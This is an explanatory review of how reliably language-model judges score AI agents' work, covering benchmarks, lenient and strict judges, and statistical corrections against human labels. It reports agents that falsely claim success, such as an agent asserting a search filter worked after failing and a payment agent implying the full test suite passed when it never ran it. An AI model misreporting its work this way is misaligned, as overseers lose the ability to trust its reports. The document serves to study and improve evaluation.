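The judges mostly erred by treating partial evidence as full proof or by adding requirements that the criterion didn't contain. In an example adapted from a real run, a criterion required the agent not to reveal its hidden instructions. When the user asked for a secret key, the agent refused but cited the hidden rule as its reason. The judge marked the criterion as met because the agent had refused. In another case, a criterion required replies in Chinese, but DeepSeek V4 Pro passed an English reply because the user's request was in English.

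The three best judges of coding records mostly made different mistakes. Their sets of errors overlapped by an average of 20.6%, so disagreement between two strong judges is a useful sign that a person should read the record.

### Batching, wording and majority votes

Peng and colleagues also varied the settings for six of the models on a fifth of the benchmark. Asking about several criteria in one call reduced accuracy the most. On coding records, GLM-5.1 lost 4.9 points with two criteria per call and 35.4 points with five. Every model lost accuracy with four or five criteria per call, often more than ten points. The effect on research reports was much smaller. A loss of 35 points would make a typical judge less accurate than guessing, so a developer who scores a whole rubric in one call to save money should first measure the effect on accuracy.

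Changing the wording of the judges' instructions helped some judges and hurt others. An instruction to accept only explicit and complete evidence raised Qwen3.5-27B's score on coding records by 11.8 points and lowered Kimi K2.6's by 9.2. More flexible wording lowered the scores of five of the six models. Peng and colleagues conclude that weaker models are more sensitive to wording, but Kimi K2.6, the strongest of the six on coding, doesn't fit that pattern well.

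Small differences in these tests mean little. If failures were as common in the sample as in the full set, the sample had only about four failures among the coding criteria on tool use. Changing the verdict on one of those four would move the overall score by about three points. A few changed verdicts may explain some of the wording effects, but the losses from batching are too large and too consistent to explain this way.

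A majority vote over repeated calls gave modest gains, most of them within three to five votes. With five votes, DeepSeek V4 Flash gained 4.3 points on coding records and Seed 2.0 Pro gained 0.3. Voting helps only on criteria that the judge usually gets right. If one call is right with probability *p*, and the calls are independent, the majority of three calls is right with probability

*p*³ + 3*p*²(1 − *p*)

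If each independent vote by a judge has probability *p* of being right, the majority of three votes is right with probability 0.90 when *p* = 0.8, but 0.22 when *p* = 0.3. Voting therefore makes an error more likely on criteria the judge usually gets wrong. GPT-OSS-120B was usually wrong on about a fifth of the coding criteria, and it scored 3.6 points lower with nine votes than with one.

### Partly met criteria

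RuVerBench has only yes-or-no labels, so it cannot record that a criterion was partly met. *Agent-ValueBench* (Dong, Feng and colleagues, 2026) scores each criterion as 0 (not met), 1 (partly met) or 2 (clearly met). It tests which of two conflicting values, such as loyalty and fairness, an agent's actions favour. Three psychologists independently scored 100 runs using the same rubrics as the judge, without knowing which model had produced a run or how the judge had scored it.

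The judge and the psychologists gave the same score on 91.8% of 1,080 rubric items. The average difference was 0.09 points, so nearly all the disagreements were by one level. In the most common disagreement, the psychologists gave a 1, for a partly met criterion, and the judge gave a 2, for full credit.

Differences in the instructions may explain some of this leniency. The psychologists' scoring sheet had a rule to choose the lower defensible score when the evidence was ambiguous, but the judge's prompt did not. Adding the rule to the prompt would be an easy way to test this.

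These errors did little harm to the benchmark's main purpose. In 92 of the 100 runs, the judge agreed with the psychologists on which value the run favoured, or that it was a near-tie. The errors would matter more in a pass-or-fail decision, where a judge that gave full credit to the payment agent's partial repair would approve code that pays out the wrong amount.

### Web and desktop agents

In 2025, AI judges of web agents too often reported success. For *AgentRewardBench*, Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2025) had six experts label 1,302 runs and then tested 12 judges against those labels. None reached 70% precision, meaning that more than 30% of the runs each judge called successful were failures. The benchmarks' own checking programs had 83.8% precision but recognised only 55.9% of the real successes. One program rejected a correct answer because it was a full sentence rather than just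 the name of a national park.

The judges' errors could also change the ranking of agents. On the WebArena tasks, the experts found that an agent built on GPT-4o succeeded in 42.3% of runs and one built on Qwen2.5-VL in 33.3%. A GPT-4o judge put the rates at 50.0% and 52.6%. It overrated both agents, but overrated the Qwen2.5-VL agent enough to rank it first, even though the other agent used the same model as the judge.

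Those models are now old. *To Jev or Not to Jev* tested newer judges on 292 runs from the same collection. The judges that write out their answers had a precision of 77 to 89% but a recall of only 35 to 65%, so they missed many successes. A judge with 80% precision and 50% recall would report a 20% success rate for these runs, when the true rate was 32%. The test's design may explain some of the missed successes, because the judges received no screenshots and only shortened versions of the final page and the agent's reasoning.

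Accuracy also varied widely between dimensions. The study measured it with F1, which is high only when precision and recall are both high. The same judges scored 84 to 90% for detecting needless repetition and 27 to 34% for side effects. Side effects are harder to detect because the judge must work out which actions the user didn't want, while repeated steps are visible in the log. A judge would therefore be more likely to detect the payment agent's dozen visits to the configuration file than an unrequested change to another file.

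Desktop tasks are longer: half of the test items in *AgentHorizon* (Lù, Vattikonda and colleagues, 2026) have at least 121 steps. The researchers asked people to write pairs of similar instructions and record themselves carrying out each one. To create a failure, they matched a recording with the other instruction in its pair, so the work looked complete but didn't carry out the instruction. When they withheld the instruction, the model Qwen 3.6 27B called 98.9% of the recordings successful.

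On the 528 hardest items, the best judge, GPT-5.5 with tools, had a balanced accuracy of 80.9%. It caught 90.0% of the failures but failed to recognise 28% of the successes. Claude Opus 4.7 was more even, recognising 75.4% of the failures and 76.7% of the successes. These figures understate the judges' overall accuracy because the researchers selected items that three other models often misjudged. On the easier items, the two judges scored 92.6% and 94.6%. The recordings show people at work, so the test doesn't cover an agent's loops, crashes or false claims.

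Specific criteria seem to help judges. On phone tasks, *iPrefBench* (2026) reports 95.7% agreement between judge and human on individual rubric criteria, with a kappa of 0.89. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) replaced the general question of whether a coding run was correct with three narrower ones about the requirements, the output format and signs of errors. Each question alone gave an accuracy of 75.2 to 76.4%, and all three together gave a slightly higher 78.3%.

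Changing the judge can alter an agent's reported success rate more than most improvements to the agent do. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) compared a new judge with the judges supplied with three web benchmarks. Success rates were lower under the new judge in all six comparisons, and in the most extreme case the rate fell from 74.6% to 37.9%. The new judge almost never passed a run that a person had marked as a failure, so the older judges probably passed too many runs.

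### Why agent records are hard to read

An agent's work is hard to judge partly because of its length. In RuVerBench, the coding records average 49,400 tokens (the word fragments in which models process text) and the research reports average 7,100. The evidence is also scattered, so a judge may have to examine every tool call in the record to check a rule about tool use.

A judge can also miss an early mistake when the later work is competent. In one *AgentHorizon* recording, the instruction asked for a logo with a triangle, and the person drew a pentagon. The rest of the 115 steps, including the colouring and export, went as requested. A judge that looks mainly at the end of the run sees a finished logo and may miss the wrong shape. *OSWorld-Pro* (2026) scores the process as well as the result. For every step, its judge decides which part of the task the agent was working on and whether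 it made progress. Some of the runs have hundreds of steps.

Tools for searching the record don't reliably improve a judge's accuracy. With tools, GPT-5.5's balanced accuracy on the hard desktop items rose from 68.6% to 80.9%, but Qwen 3.6 27B's fell from 77.6% to 70.4%. Lù and colleagues point out that the set-ups with and without tools also differed in how they selected screenshots and handled long inputs, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the tools.

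The judge may also be unable to check what a tool or screen showed. In *AgentRewardBench*, a user asked for the product in the second row and second column of a page. The agent opened a product from the first row but wrote that it was the right one. The judge had no screenshot and accepted the agent's claim. Missing information can also make a judge fail a correct run. In *AgentHorizon*, Claude Opus 4.7 rejected a correct run because it concluded that a copy of some code was in the program's default folder instead of the one the user had named.

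Judges also treat an agent's claims as evidence. Lù and colleagues describe an agent that tried several times to apply a search filter, failed, and then claimed it had succeeded. The judge repeated the claim in its own reasoning and marked the run as successful. In another run, the user wanted to buy the cheapest cereal with a character on the box. The agent put the right cereal in the cart but stopped without buying it, and the judge wrote that the agent had bought it.

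A rubric can warn against this. Peng and colleagues told their annotators that a plan to do something doesn't prove the agent did it, and that they should check both the tool call and its result. The judge's prompt in Agent-ValueBench ranks tool outputs and changes to the system first as evidence, tool calls second and the agent's reasoning last. For the payment run, either rule would direct the judge to look for a command that runs the full suite, which the record doesn't contain.

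### When human raters disagree

People don't always agree either. In *AgentRewardBench*, two experts gave the same verdict on success for 89.3% of the runs they both labelled. In *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026), two to four people labelled each of 931 runs, and pairs of them agreed 88.4% of the time.

Raters' mistakes limit what any test of a judge can show. Suppose two raters each get 5% of verdicts wrong, independently. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, which is 0.95² + 0.05², or about 90.5% of the time. A perfect judge would agree with either rater only 95% of the time, and a judge that agreed more often would be repeating some of that rater's mistakes. If both raters make the same mistake, for instance because the same confident report misled them, the test treats their wrong verdict as correct.

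A judge can also match one expert's way of scoring more closely than another's. In *PsychAgent* (2026), a study of AI counselling sessions, agreement between two human raters was 0.675 on a version of kappa for ordered scores, while the judge's agreement was 0.770 with the first rater and 0.877 with the second. The judge would have looked better if the study had used only the second rater than if it had used only the first. The high agreement in *iPrefBench* is therefore hard to interpret, because only one person rated each run.

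Using several raters and resolving their disagreements makes labels more reliable, but it can remove the difficult cases. *AgentHorizon* started with 850 possible successes, each a recording matched with its own instruction. It excluded 327 of them because reviewers' concerns remained unresolved, but it still matched every recording with the other instruction in its pair and counted that as a failure. The remaining successes were probably clearer than the work a judge would see in practice.

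A judge that agrees with people about as well as they agree with one another is roughly as good as one more rater. In *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, the new judge had a kappa of 0.58 with people on whether a task succeeded, compared with 0.53 to 0.57 between people. On the quality of the process, its kappa with people was 0.43, compared with 0.36 to 0.45 between people. The judge matched human raters on both, but even people agreed so little about process that a process score is weak evidence, whether it comes from a person or a model. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026) found a similar pattern outside agent records. People agreed less with one another and with the judge on open-ended tasks than on a task with a fixed target, which suggests that agreement fell because the tasks were subjective, not because the judge was faulty.

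A judge can still establish the facts behind a disputed score. Experts may disagree about how much the payment agent's false claim should lower its score, but they can all confirm from the record that the agent never ran the full test suite. A developer can therefore ask the judge for the facts and let people decide how much they matter.

A judge's average scores can be informative even when its single verdicts are unreliable. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), judges and people rated samples of text for qualities such as deference and guardedness. Their ratings of individual samples correlated at between 0.14 and 0.60, and they agreed substantially better on each model's average. But averaging removes only random errors. The GPT-4o judge that ranked two web agents in the wrong order had overrated one more than the other,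 and more runs like those would not have corrected the ranking. Developers can estimate and correct some errors of this kind with a sample of human labels.

Comparing the judge with each expert separately also helps. If the judge and every expert rate Agent A above Agent B, that is good evidence that A is better, even if their scores differ. If the experts are split, the developer should report the split, because the judge's verdict is just one more opinion and can't resolve their disagreement.

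## Strict and lenient judges, random variation, and correction against human scores

A judge's score can differ from an expert's because the judge is consistently strict or lenient, or because its scores vary at random, and the two problems need different remedies. Suppose experts give the payment run 3 out of 5 for efficiency, and a judge scores it five times and returns 2, 1, 2, 3 and 2. The scores vary because a language model usually chooses its words partly at random. Their average is 2, one point below the experts' score. If the judge also scores other runs about a point too low, it is strict. If it scores them too high, it is lenient. Repeating the scoring more times would reduce the random variation in the average, but the average would stay near 2.

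A judge's severity cancels out when comparing two agents if the same judge lowers both scores by the same amount. It matters more when a score has to reach a threshold.

### An audit of twelve essay judges

Some of the most detailed measurements of severity come from student essays. *LLM Judges as Raters*, released in August 2026 by independent researcher Veerendra Kumar Sunkavalli, audited twelve models from four providers on 2,377 essays. Sunkavalli pre-registered the audit, fixing the hypotheses and rules of analysis before collecting the data. Of the essays, 977 were Portuguese practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's national secondary-school exam, and were scored from 0 to 1,000. The other 1,400 were in English, and two trained people had scored each of them. Every model scored each essay at least three times, except for one that became unavailable before the English half. The audit took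 about 110,000 model calls and cost roughly $460.

On the Portuguese essays, the most lenient judge scored 30 points above the human average and the strictest scored 189 points below it. But all twelve judges had similar correlations with the human scores, between 0.47 and 0.56.

| Judge | Average difference from the human score | Correlation with the human score |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +30 | 0.50 |
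| Qwen3 32B | −55 | 0.49 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −147 | 0.56 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −189 | 0.53 |

Correlation can't show how strict a judge is because it measures only whether two sets of scores rise and fall together. Subtracting 100 points from every score a judge gives leaves the correlation unchanged. A developer who picks the judge with the highest correlation would choose Opus 4.6 here and get scores that are 147 points too low on average.

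Trained people differ much less. On the English essays, the two human raters' averages were about 1% of the scale apart, while the gap between the harshest and most lenient model judges was 15 to 33% of the scale. This comparison is slightly unfair because it sets the extremes of eleven models against a single pair of people. Sunkavalli also compared standard deviations and still found 8 to 15 times as much variation in severity among the judges as between the human raters.

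Severity may also depend on the quality of the work. The judges scored the weakest fifth of the Portuguese essays 62 points above the human score on average, and the strongest fifth 216 points below. Some of this is a statistical artefact, because the essays with the highest human scores include some that the human rater overrated, and a second rater will tend to score those lower. The English essays allowed a fairer test. Two people had scored each one, so Sunkavalli could group the essays by one person's scores and compare the judges with the other's. The judges still narrowed the gap between weak and strong essays on two of the four sets, but not on the third, and on the fourth they widened it.

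A judge's severity also changes with its instructions. Rewording a Portuguese rubric barely changed the judges' order from lenient to strict (a rank correlation of 0.89), but rewording an English rubric changed it more (0.56). A developer therefore has to measure severity on the rubric the judge will use, and again whenever the judge model changes.

### What repetition can and can't fix

A single score on the Portuguese essays typically differs from the judge's own long-run average by about 43 points, based on the audit's estimate of random variation. Averaging *k* scores divides this difference by the square root of *k*, so averaging three scores reduces it to 25 points and averaging ten reduces it to 14. Sonnet 4.6 would still be 189 points too strict, however many scores were averaged.

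Random variation was a small problem. On a reliability scale where 1 means perfectly repeatable, nine of the judges reached 0.80 with a single score, and the other three needed two. Much of the variation came from temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its words. Setting it to zero removed between 38% and 100% of the variation, depending on the judge, and changed average scores by no more than 9 points. This costs less than getting stable scores by calling the judge several times.

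Stable scores weren't necessarily accurate. On three of the four English sets, even the best judge's average over three calls differed more from a human's score than a second human's score did. On the first set, the typical difference was 0.85 points between the best judge and a human, and 0.63 between the two humans.

Using several models doesn't remove a bias that most of them share. *LLM-As-a-Judge Bias*, from AICET, a centre at the National University of Singapore, describes a test in which 14 models checked feedback on 366 faulty Python programs. A majority vote reduced the largest error only from 17.6% to 14.8%. Rejecting feedback whenever at least four of the 14 judges objected reduced it to 2.8%, which suggests that most of the panel was too lenient. A statistical correction based on human labels reduced it the most, to 1.2%, but the labelling took about 200 hours of work.

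### Correcting scores with a human sample

The simplest correction for severity is to have people score a sample, find the judge's average difference from their scores, and subtract it from the judge's other scores. Sunkavalli tested this on essays outside the sample. Using 10 human-scored essays achieved most of the possible improvement, reducing the average judge's typical error from 191 points to 167. Using 30 reduced it to 162, and 100 to 160. Fitting a straight line, which also corrects for a judge that uses too much or too little of the scale, reduced it to 154.

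The remaining error is large because the judges also ranked the essays differently from the human scores, and subtracting the same number from every score can't change their order. The human scores also contain errors, which no correction of the judge would remove.

Correction made pass-or-fail decisions much more accurate. With a pass mark of 600, Nova Lite, the strictest of the cheap judges, wrongly failed 56% of all the essays. After correction with 100 human-scored essays, it wrongly failed 10% and wrongly passed 16%. About a quarter of its decisions were still wrong, which is too many to rely on the judge alone.

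These results come from one author's preprint and from models on one serving platform, Amazon Bedrock. The correction tests were not part of the pre-registered plan. The human scores for the Portuguese essays came from practice websites that don't identify their raters, and a limit on output length kept the judges from reasoning at length before scoring. More importantly, an essay is much shorter than most agent records and contains no tool calls to check. The spread among agent judges may therefore be much larger or smaller than 219 points. But agent judges can be lenient too, since the GPT-4o judge overrated two web agents.

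### Correcting a pass rate

Yes-or-no verdicts can't be shifted up or down a scale, so a pass rate needs a different correction, based on two rates. Sensitivity, also called recall, is the share of truly met criteria that the judge marks "met". Specificity is the share of unmet criteria that it marks "not met". In the earlier example of 100 criteria, the judge's sensitivity is 82/85, or 96.5%, and its specificity is 7/15, or 46.7%.

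The judge's observed pass rate contains the met criteria that it recognises and the unmet criteria that it wrongly passes:

observed = sensitivity × true + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true)

Collecting the terms that contain the true rate gives

observed = true × (sensitivity + specificity − 1) + (1 − specificity)

and solving for the true rate gives

true = (observed + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

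Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this formula in 1978 for medical screening tests. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to AI judges. For an observed pass rate of 90%, the example gives

true = (0.900 + 0.467 − 1) / (0.965 + 0.467 − 1) = 0.85

This matches the rate that the person found because the error rates come from the same 100 criteria. The formula becomes useful when the judge scores new work. If the judge passes 80% of another agent's criteria and makes errors at the same rates, the true figure is about 62%. The real gap between the two agents is then 23 points, but the judge's scores differ by only 10 because it passes more than half of the criteria that an agent fails.

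The denominator, sensitivity + specificity − 1, is called Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts don't depend on the quality of the work. The closer it is to zero, the more the formula magnifies any error in the other numbers. The example judge has a J of 0.43, so the correction more than doubles differences between observed rates.

### How uncertain the corrected rate is

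The example's specificity is estimated from only 15 failures. If the judge had caught one more of them, the second agent's corrected rate would be 67% instead of 62%, and if it had caught one fewer, the rate would be 55%.

Suppose the judge passes 90% of 1,000 new criteria. An ordinary 95% confidence interval, which ignores the judge's errors, runs from 88% to 92% and excludes the corrected figure of 85%. The interval that Lee and colleagues recommend also accounts for the uncertainty in sensitivity and specificity, and runs from about 73% to 98%. Even if the judge scored a million criteria, this interval would only narrow to between 75% and 98%. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) derives the same limit, showing that more judge scores reduce one source of uncertainty but not the uncertainty from the human sample.

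The 100 human labels give a better estimate without the judge: 85%, with an interval of roughly 78% to 92%, if the criteria were a random sample of the agent's work. Lee and colleagues calculated that a judge with equal sensitivity and specificity must get more than about 85% of verdicts right for the correction to beat using the same number of human labels directly, even with unlimited judge scores. None of the seven judges they tested on votes between chat answers was good enough, though GPT-4.1-mini was good enough on an easier benchmark.

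The correction works when its assumptions hold. In Lee and colleagues' simulations, with 1,000 judged items and 200 human labels, the uncorrected interval almost never contained the true rate, while the corrected one did about 95% of the time. On the chat votes, the corrected intervals for six models were between 18 and 27 points wide. These widths reflect the real uncertainty, but they are too large to separate two agents of similar ability.

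Choosing more carefully which runs to label can narrow the interval. Because specificity is the less certain of the two rates in the example, Lee and colleagues' approach would split the 100 labels into roughly 30 failures and 70 successes, instead of 15 and 85. A developer could find more failures by collecting runs with known faults. But if those faults are more obvious than the ones agents normally make, the judge will catch a larger share of them and its specificity will look too high.

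Very small samples can also make a judge look perfect. If the judge happens to miss no successes in one sample, its estimated sensitivity is 100%, though it might miss several in the next. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) therefore treats sensitivity as uncertain even when the sample contains no misses. It has only 48 items per condition for estimating the error rates, and it concludes that the corrected rates are too imprecise to serve as the main result.

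### When error rates differ between agents

Applying one set of error rates to several agents assumes that the judge makes mistakes equally often on all of them. That is doubtful, since some agents confidently report work they haven't done and others state plainly what failed.

Suppose two agents each meet 80% of their criteria, and the judge correctly passes 95% of the criteria each one meets. It catches 70% of Agent A's failures, because A reports them, but only 30% of Agent B's. The judge then passes 82% of A's criteria and 90% of B's. If a developer measures the judge's error rates on A and uses them to correct both scores, A's score becomes 80%, which is correct, but B's becomes 92%. The correction widens B's false lead from 8 points to 12.

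This also happened with real models. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on exam questions with known answers. In biology, Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate. Scores from the judge, Mistral Large, put Gemma 12.7 points behind, and correction with shared error rates put it 33.0 points behind, with a confidence interval entirely below zero. The judge had a J of 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's.

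A similar J for each model doesn't guarantee a correct comparison. In mathematics, the difference in J was small enough to be due to chance, and Gemma was only 0.3 points more accurate than the other model. The shared correction still put Gemma 8.9 points behind, which was less accurate than the raw difference of 4.6. Fiedler therefore treats J and its difference between models only as warning signs that a correction is unsafe, not as evidence that it is safe.

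Correction can also go wrong when the judge's error rates were measured on work of a different difficulty. *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026) estimated judges' error rates on a full benchmark and then used them to correct accuracy on easier parts of it. Of 35 corrected figures, 30 came out above 100%. A developer can see that such a figure is impossible, but the same mistake could as easily turn 70% into a believable 80%.

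### Prediction-powered inference

A developer who has human labels for some of each agent's own work can use a method called prediction-powered inference. It starts from the human result and uses the judge to adjust for chance differences between the labelled sample and the rest of the work:

estimate = human rate on the sample + λ × (judge's rate on the other work − judge's rate on the sample)

Suppose a person finds that an agent met 85 of 100 randomly chosen criteria, and the judge passes 90 of the same 100. On 1,000 other criteria from the same agent, the judge passes 86%. The sample was apparently a little easier than the rest, so the estimate should come down. The original method sets λ to 1, which gives 85 + (86 − 90) = 81%. A refinement called PPI++ chooses the λ that makes the estimate most precise, here about 0.56, which gives 83%.

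The margin of error shrinks from 7.0 points with human labels alone to about 6.1, roughly what 30 more human labels would achieve. The gain is modest because this judge's verdicts don't match the person's very closely. With a useless judge, λ approaches zero and the result depends almost entirely on the human labels, so a poor judge does much less damage here than in the Rogan–Gladen formula.

In Fiedler's mathematics comparison, PPI++ put Gemma 0.9 points behind, which is close to the truth. In biology, it correctly put Gemma ahead, but by 14.9 points instead of 4.8. PPI++ was the best method in the study, but even its results are unreliable with such a weak judge.

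Lee and colleagues prefer the Rogan–Gladen formula because prediction-powered inference needs labels from the same kind of work as the work being scored. If the labels come from an older and weaker agent, prediction-powered inference will give a wrong estimate even when the judge's error rates haven't changed. The Rogan–Gladen formula handles a change in the agent's success rate but fails when the error rates change. Fiedler's approach seems safer for comparing agents, because a new agent may well make mistakes that are easier or harder for the judge to detect. However, it requires new human labels for every agent, and developers share error rates across agents to avoid collecting them.

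### An interval for a single score

The methods above estimate an average over many verdicts, but a developer may also want to know how far to trust the judge's score for one run. Conformal prediction puts an interval around that score, based on how far the judge's scores fell from human scores on a labelled sample. If the two were within one point of each other in 90% of cases, a new score of 4 gets an interval from 3 to 5.

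*Analyzing Uncertainty of LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) tested nine versions of this method with three judge models on summaries and reasoning answers. They use the probabilities the judge assigns to each possible score, so some items get narrower intervals and they need only one call to the judge per item. A wide interval is a good reason to have a person read the run. But the 90% is an average over all items, so if long agent records are harder to judge, their intervals may contain the human score much less often.

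### Choosing the human sample

The sample size needed depends on what the sample is for. Chrome for Developers' *Build an expert judge*, a Google guide, suggests that experts label 30 to 50 samples as pass or fail and write down their reasons. That is enough to discover that a judge misunderstands the rubric, but too few to estimate specificity, since 40 samples with a 15% failure rate contain only six failures.

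The guide also suggests saving time by having experts correct labels that a model proposes. This is risky when the labels are used to measure a judge. An expert who sees a plausible verdict first may accept it, and the judge will then appear to agree with people more than it does. Experts should label at least part of the sample without seeing any model's verdict.

Evaluators must also choose between labelling more items and asking more people about each one. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks systematically ignore how humans disagree, Google study finds* reports on simulations by Google Research and the Rochester Institute of Technology. When the reference label is a majority vote, a fixed budget is best spent on many items with a few raters each. To capture the range of human opinion, an evaluation generally needs more than ten raters per item. For a criterion such as "the agent ran the full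 test suite", using a few raters per item makes sense because they can check the answer in the record.

### Google's guidance and what to report

*Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that Google issued guidance on auditing judges in October 2026. Google recommends that developers score the same output several times to see how much the scores vary, compare the judge with human experts using measures that correct for chance agreement, and use more than one judge.

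Repeated scoring is worth doing, but it can't show how strict or lenient a judge is. The advice to correct agreement figures for chance has strong support. Norman and colleagues (2026) tested 21 judges in about 541,000 judgments, and the correction lowered the judges' agreement figures by 33 to 41 percentage points on one set of chat answers. Google also suggests that comparing at least two models can help teams notice when evaluations get worse without immediate human review. That works if one judge changes and the other doesn't. Two equally lenient judges will agree and both be wrong, so a team still needs some human labels.

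Fiedler recommends stating whether a result is raw or corrected, which method produced it, how many human labels it used, and whether those labels came from the same model's output. The report should also give the judge's sensitivity, specificity and J, each with an interval. For the example judge, it might read: "The judge passed 90% of 1,000 criteria. The corrected rate is 85%, with a 95% interval of 73% to 98%, based on 100 human labels that included 15 failures."

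## Whether each dimension measures what its name says

Correcting a judge's severity doesn't fix a score that measures the wrong quality, such as a score for honest reporting that depends on how confident the report sounds.

### Edits that should and shouldn't change a verdict

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, test for this problem by editing the work and scoring it again. Some edits leave the quality in question unchanged, and a valid judge should then keep its verdict. Other edits alter the quality, and a valid judge should then change its verdict. This gives two rates:

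S = share of quality-preserving edits after which the verdict stays the same

R = share of quality-changing edits after which the verdict changes

Whether an edit should change a score depends on the dimension being scored. Rewriting a sentence in a more formal style changes its tone but not whether its claim is justified. The size of the edit doesn't matter, since replacing "some" with "all" can change a claim more than rewriting a whole paragraph.

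Neither S nor R means much without the other. A judge that calls every report honest never changes its verdict, so it has an S of 1 and an R of 0. It would look perfect in a test of consistency, even though its verdict doesn't depend on the report. A judge that changes its verdict after every edit has an S of 0 and an R of 1. Both judges average 0.5, so the average can't distinguish them. Most research on judges' biases, such as their response to length or formatting, measures only S.

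The study uses scientific claims, and the quality being scored is whether a sentence claims more than its evidence supports. In the claim that a method "may improve performance in this basin", a scope edit could change "this basin" to "all basins", which widens what the claim covers. A strength edit could change "may improve" to "improves", which makes the claim more certain without changing its coverage.

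One language model wrote the edits, and a model from another family checked them. Three people then decided, without knowing which sentence was the original, whether either sentence went beyond the evidence. The human decisions were important because a test that required the checking model to agree that each edit widened the claim would have contained only edits that a model could already detect. In an earlier version with that requirement, the checking model rejected all 12 of the strength edits in one batch. Each time, it identified the change but rated it unimportant.

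### What seven judges missed

Chen and colleagues asked seven judges for graded scores and set each judge's cut-off so that it kept its verdict after at least 90% of the harmless edits (an S of at least 0.90). At those settings, the judges kept their verdicts after nearly 95% of the harmless edits (an average S of 0.945), but changed them after only 32% of the edits that overstated a claim (an average R of 0.319). Claude Haiku 4.5 had the highest R, at 0.561, and Llama 4 Scout the lowest, at 0.093.

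| Edit | Kind | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger quantifier ("all" for "some") | Scope | 44.5% |
| Extension to a neighbouring field | Scope | 44.5% |
| One observation restated as a general property | Scope | 35.8% |
| Wider population | Scope | 29.9% |
| Conditions removed | Strength | 37.9% |
| Intensifier added ("substantially") | Strength | 23.5% |
| Hedge removed ("may") | Strength | 21.0% |
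| Clauses reordered | Harmless | 8.4% |
| More formal wording | Harmless | 5.3% |
| Formatting changed | Harmless | 2.9% |

On average, the judges responded to 38.3% of scope edits and 26.2% of strength edits. All seven responded more often to scope edits, although for one the difference was only 0.3 percentage points. A likely reason is that removing a hedge leaves a fluent sentence with no trace of the missing word. But the two groups overlap, because the judges detected removed conditions, a strength edit, more often than two of the four scope edits. The researchers later tried another grouping of the edits, which explained the results somewhat better.

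The S figure probably makes the judges look better than they are. The study dropped two kinds of harmless edit that made sentences longer, because the annotators couldn't agree that these edits left the claim unchanged. S therefore doesn't cover length, one of the best-known influences on judges. Most of the seven judges are also small or inexpensive models, and a stronger judge might have a higher R. The study describes its judges as tested in four domains but doesn't give separate results for each domain.

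Two of the paper's more interesting predictions are also untested. One is that majority votes and panels of judges would raise S without raising R. The other is that asking a model to be accurate makes its claims narrower but more certain. The abstract presents this second prediction as a finding, but the body lists the experiment as not yet done.

### Labels that surface form can predict

A judge can match the reference labels in a test without measuring the intended quality. To find out how easily, Chen and colleagues trained simple programs on surface features such as length, punctuation and short sequences of letters. The programs had no access to evidence and couldn't check whether an answer was right. The researchers applied them to five public sets of labels that developers use to test judges. On the four sets of paired answers, the programs picked the preferred answer 55 to 67% of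 the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

RewardBench limited the length of correct answers to stop judges from succeeding by preferring long ones. As a result, the shorter answer is correct in 59.7% of pairs, and a judge can beat guessing by preferring short answers instead.

The highest figure, 67.4%, came from the human votes in MT-Bench, the set of chat questions on which Zheng and colleagues tested GPT-4 as a judge. GPT-4 agreed with people more than 80% of the time, which is less impressive compared with 67% than with 50%, though the two tests may have treated ties differently. People may really prefer answers with certain surface features. A judge that follows those features would then predict their votes correctly but would still be a poor judge of whether the answers are true.

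### From scientific claims to agents' reports

Agents' reports contain the same two kinds of overstatement. If the payment agent had written "The payment test passes", changing this to "The full test suite passes" would be a scope edit. Changing "This appears to fix the rounding error" to "This fixes the rounding error" would be a strength edit. A judge may detect a scope edit more easily in an agent's record than in a scientific claim, because the log shows which tests ran. To detect a strength edit, the judge has to decide how much a single passing test proves.

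The seven judges' scores don't transfer to agents, because the judges compared one sentence with a short piece of evidence, whereas an agent's record can run to tens of thousands of tokens. A developer could still use the same method by taking 50 accurate reports, making one edit to each, having people confirm the effect, and counting how often the judge's honesty score changes. It would be best to edit only the final report, because if the developer changed a tool result in the middle of the log, the agent's later messages would no longer fit it, and the judge might respond to that contradiction instead of the intended change.

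### A judge that answered the wrong question

A judge can follow its instructions well and still produce a misleading score. *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (Rodrigues, 2026) describes an example from a system in which three agents plan a trip. Rodrigues gave the booking agent a wrong destination. In some runs the agents exchanged no messages, and in others each agent saw everything the other two wrote. A judge, GPT-4o mini, received six facts about the trip and flagged each one that an agent's output contradicted.

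In June 2026, the first version of the study reported that sharing outputs raised the hallucination rate from 49.2% to 65.8%, and concluded that the wrong information had spread between the agents. A later, unpublished revision found a rise from 28.9% to 55.4%. But an agent can mention a wrong destination without adopting it. For example, a planner might write that the booking record lists Lisbon although the task says Barcelona. The judge would flag that sentence because Lisbon is wrong, even though the sentence is an accurate and useful warning.

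Rodrigues withdrew the conclusion and had three newer judges, each from a different company, re-score 1,832 saved outputs from the revision. For each fact, the judges recorded whether the output stated a wrong value as its own, attributed a wrong value to another source, gave the correct value, or didn't mention the fact.

| Share of facts | No messages | Outputs shared | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
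| Wrong value stated as the agent's own | 12.5% | 10.4% | −2.1 |
| Wrong value attributed to another source | 14.8% | 36.9% | +22.0 |
| Any mention of a wrong value | 27.3% | 47.3% | +20.0 |

The whole increase came from reports of someone else's error. The 95% interval for the change in the first row runs from −4.6 to +0.4 points, so sharing outputs had no clear effect on false statements. According to the judges, 49 of the 50 outputs by the planner and the travel adviser in the shared runs attributed the wrong destination to another source, and the remaining output gave the correct destination.

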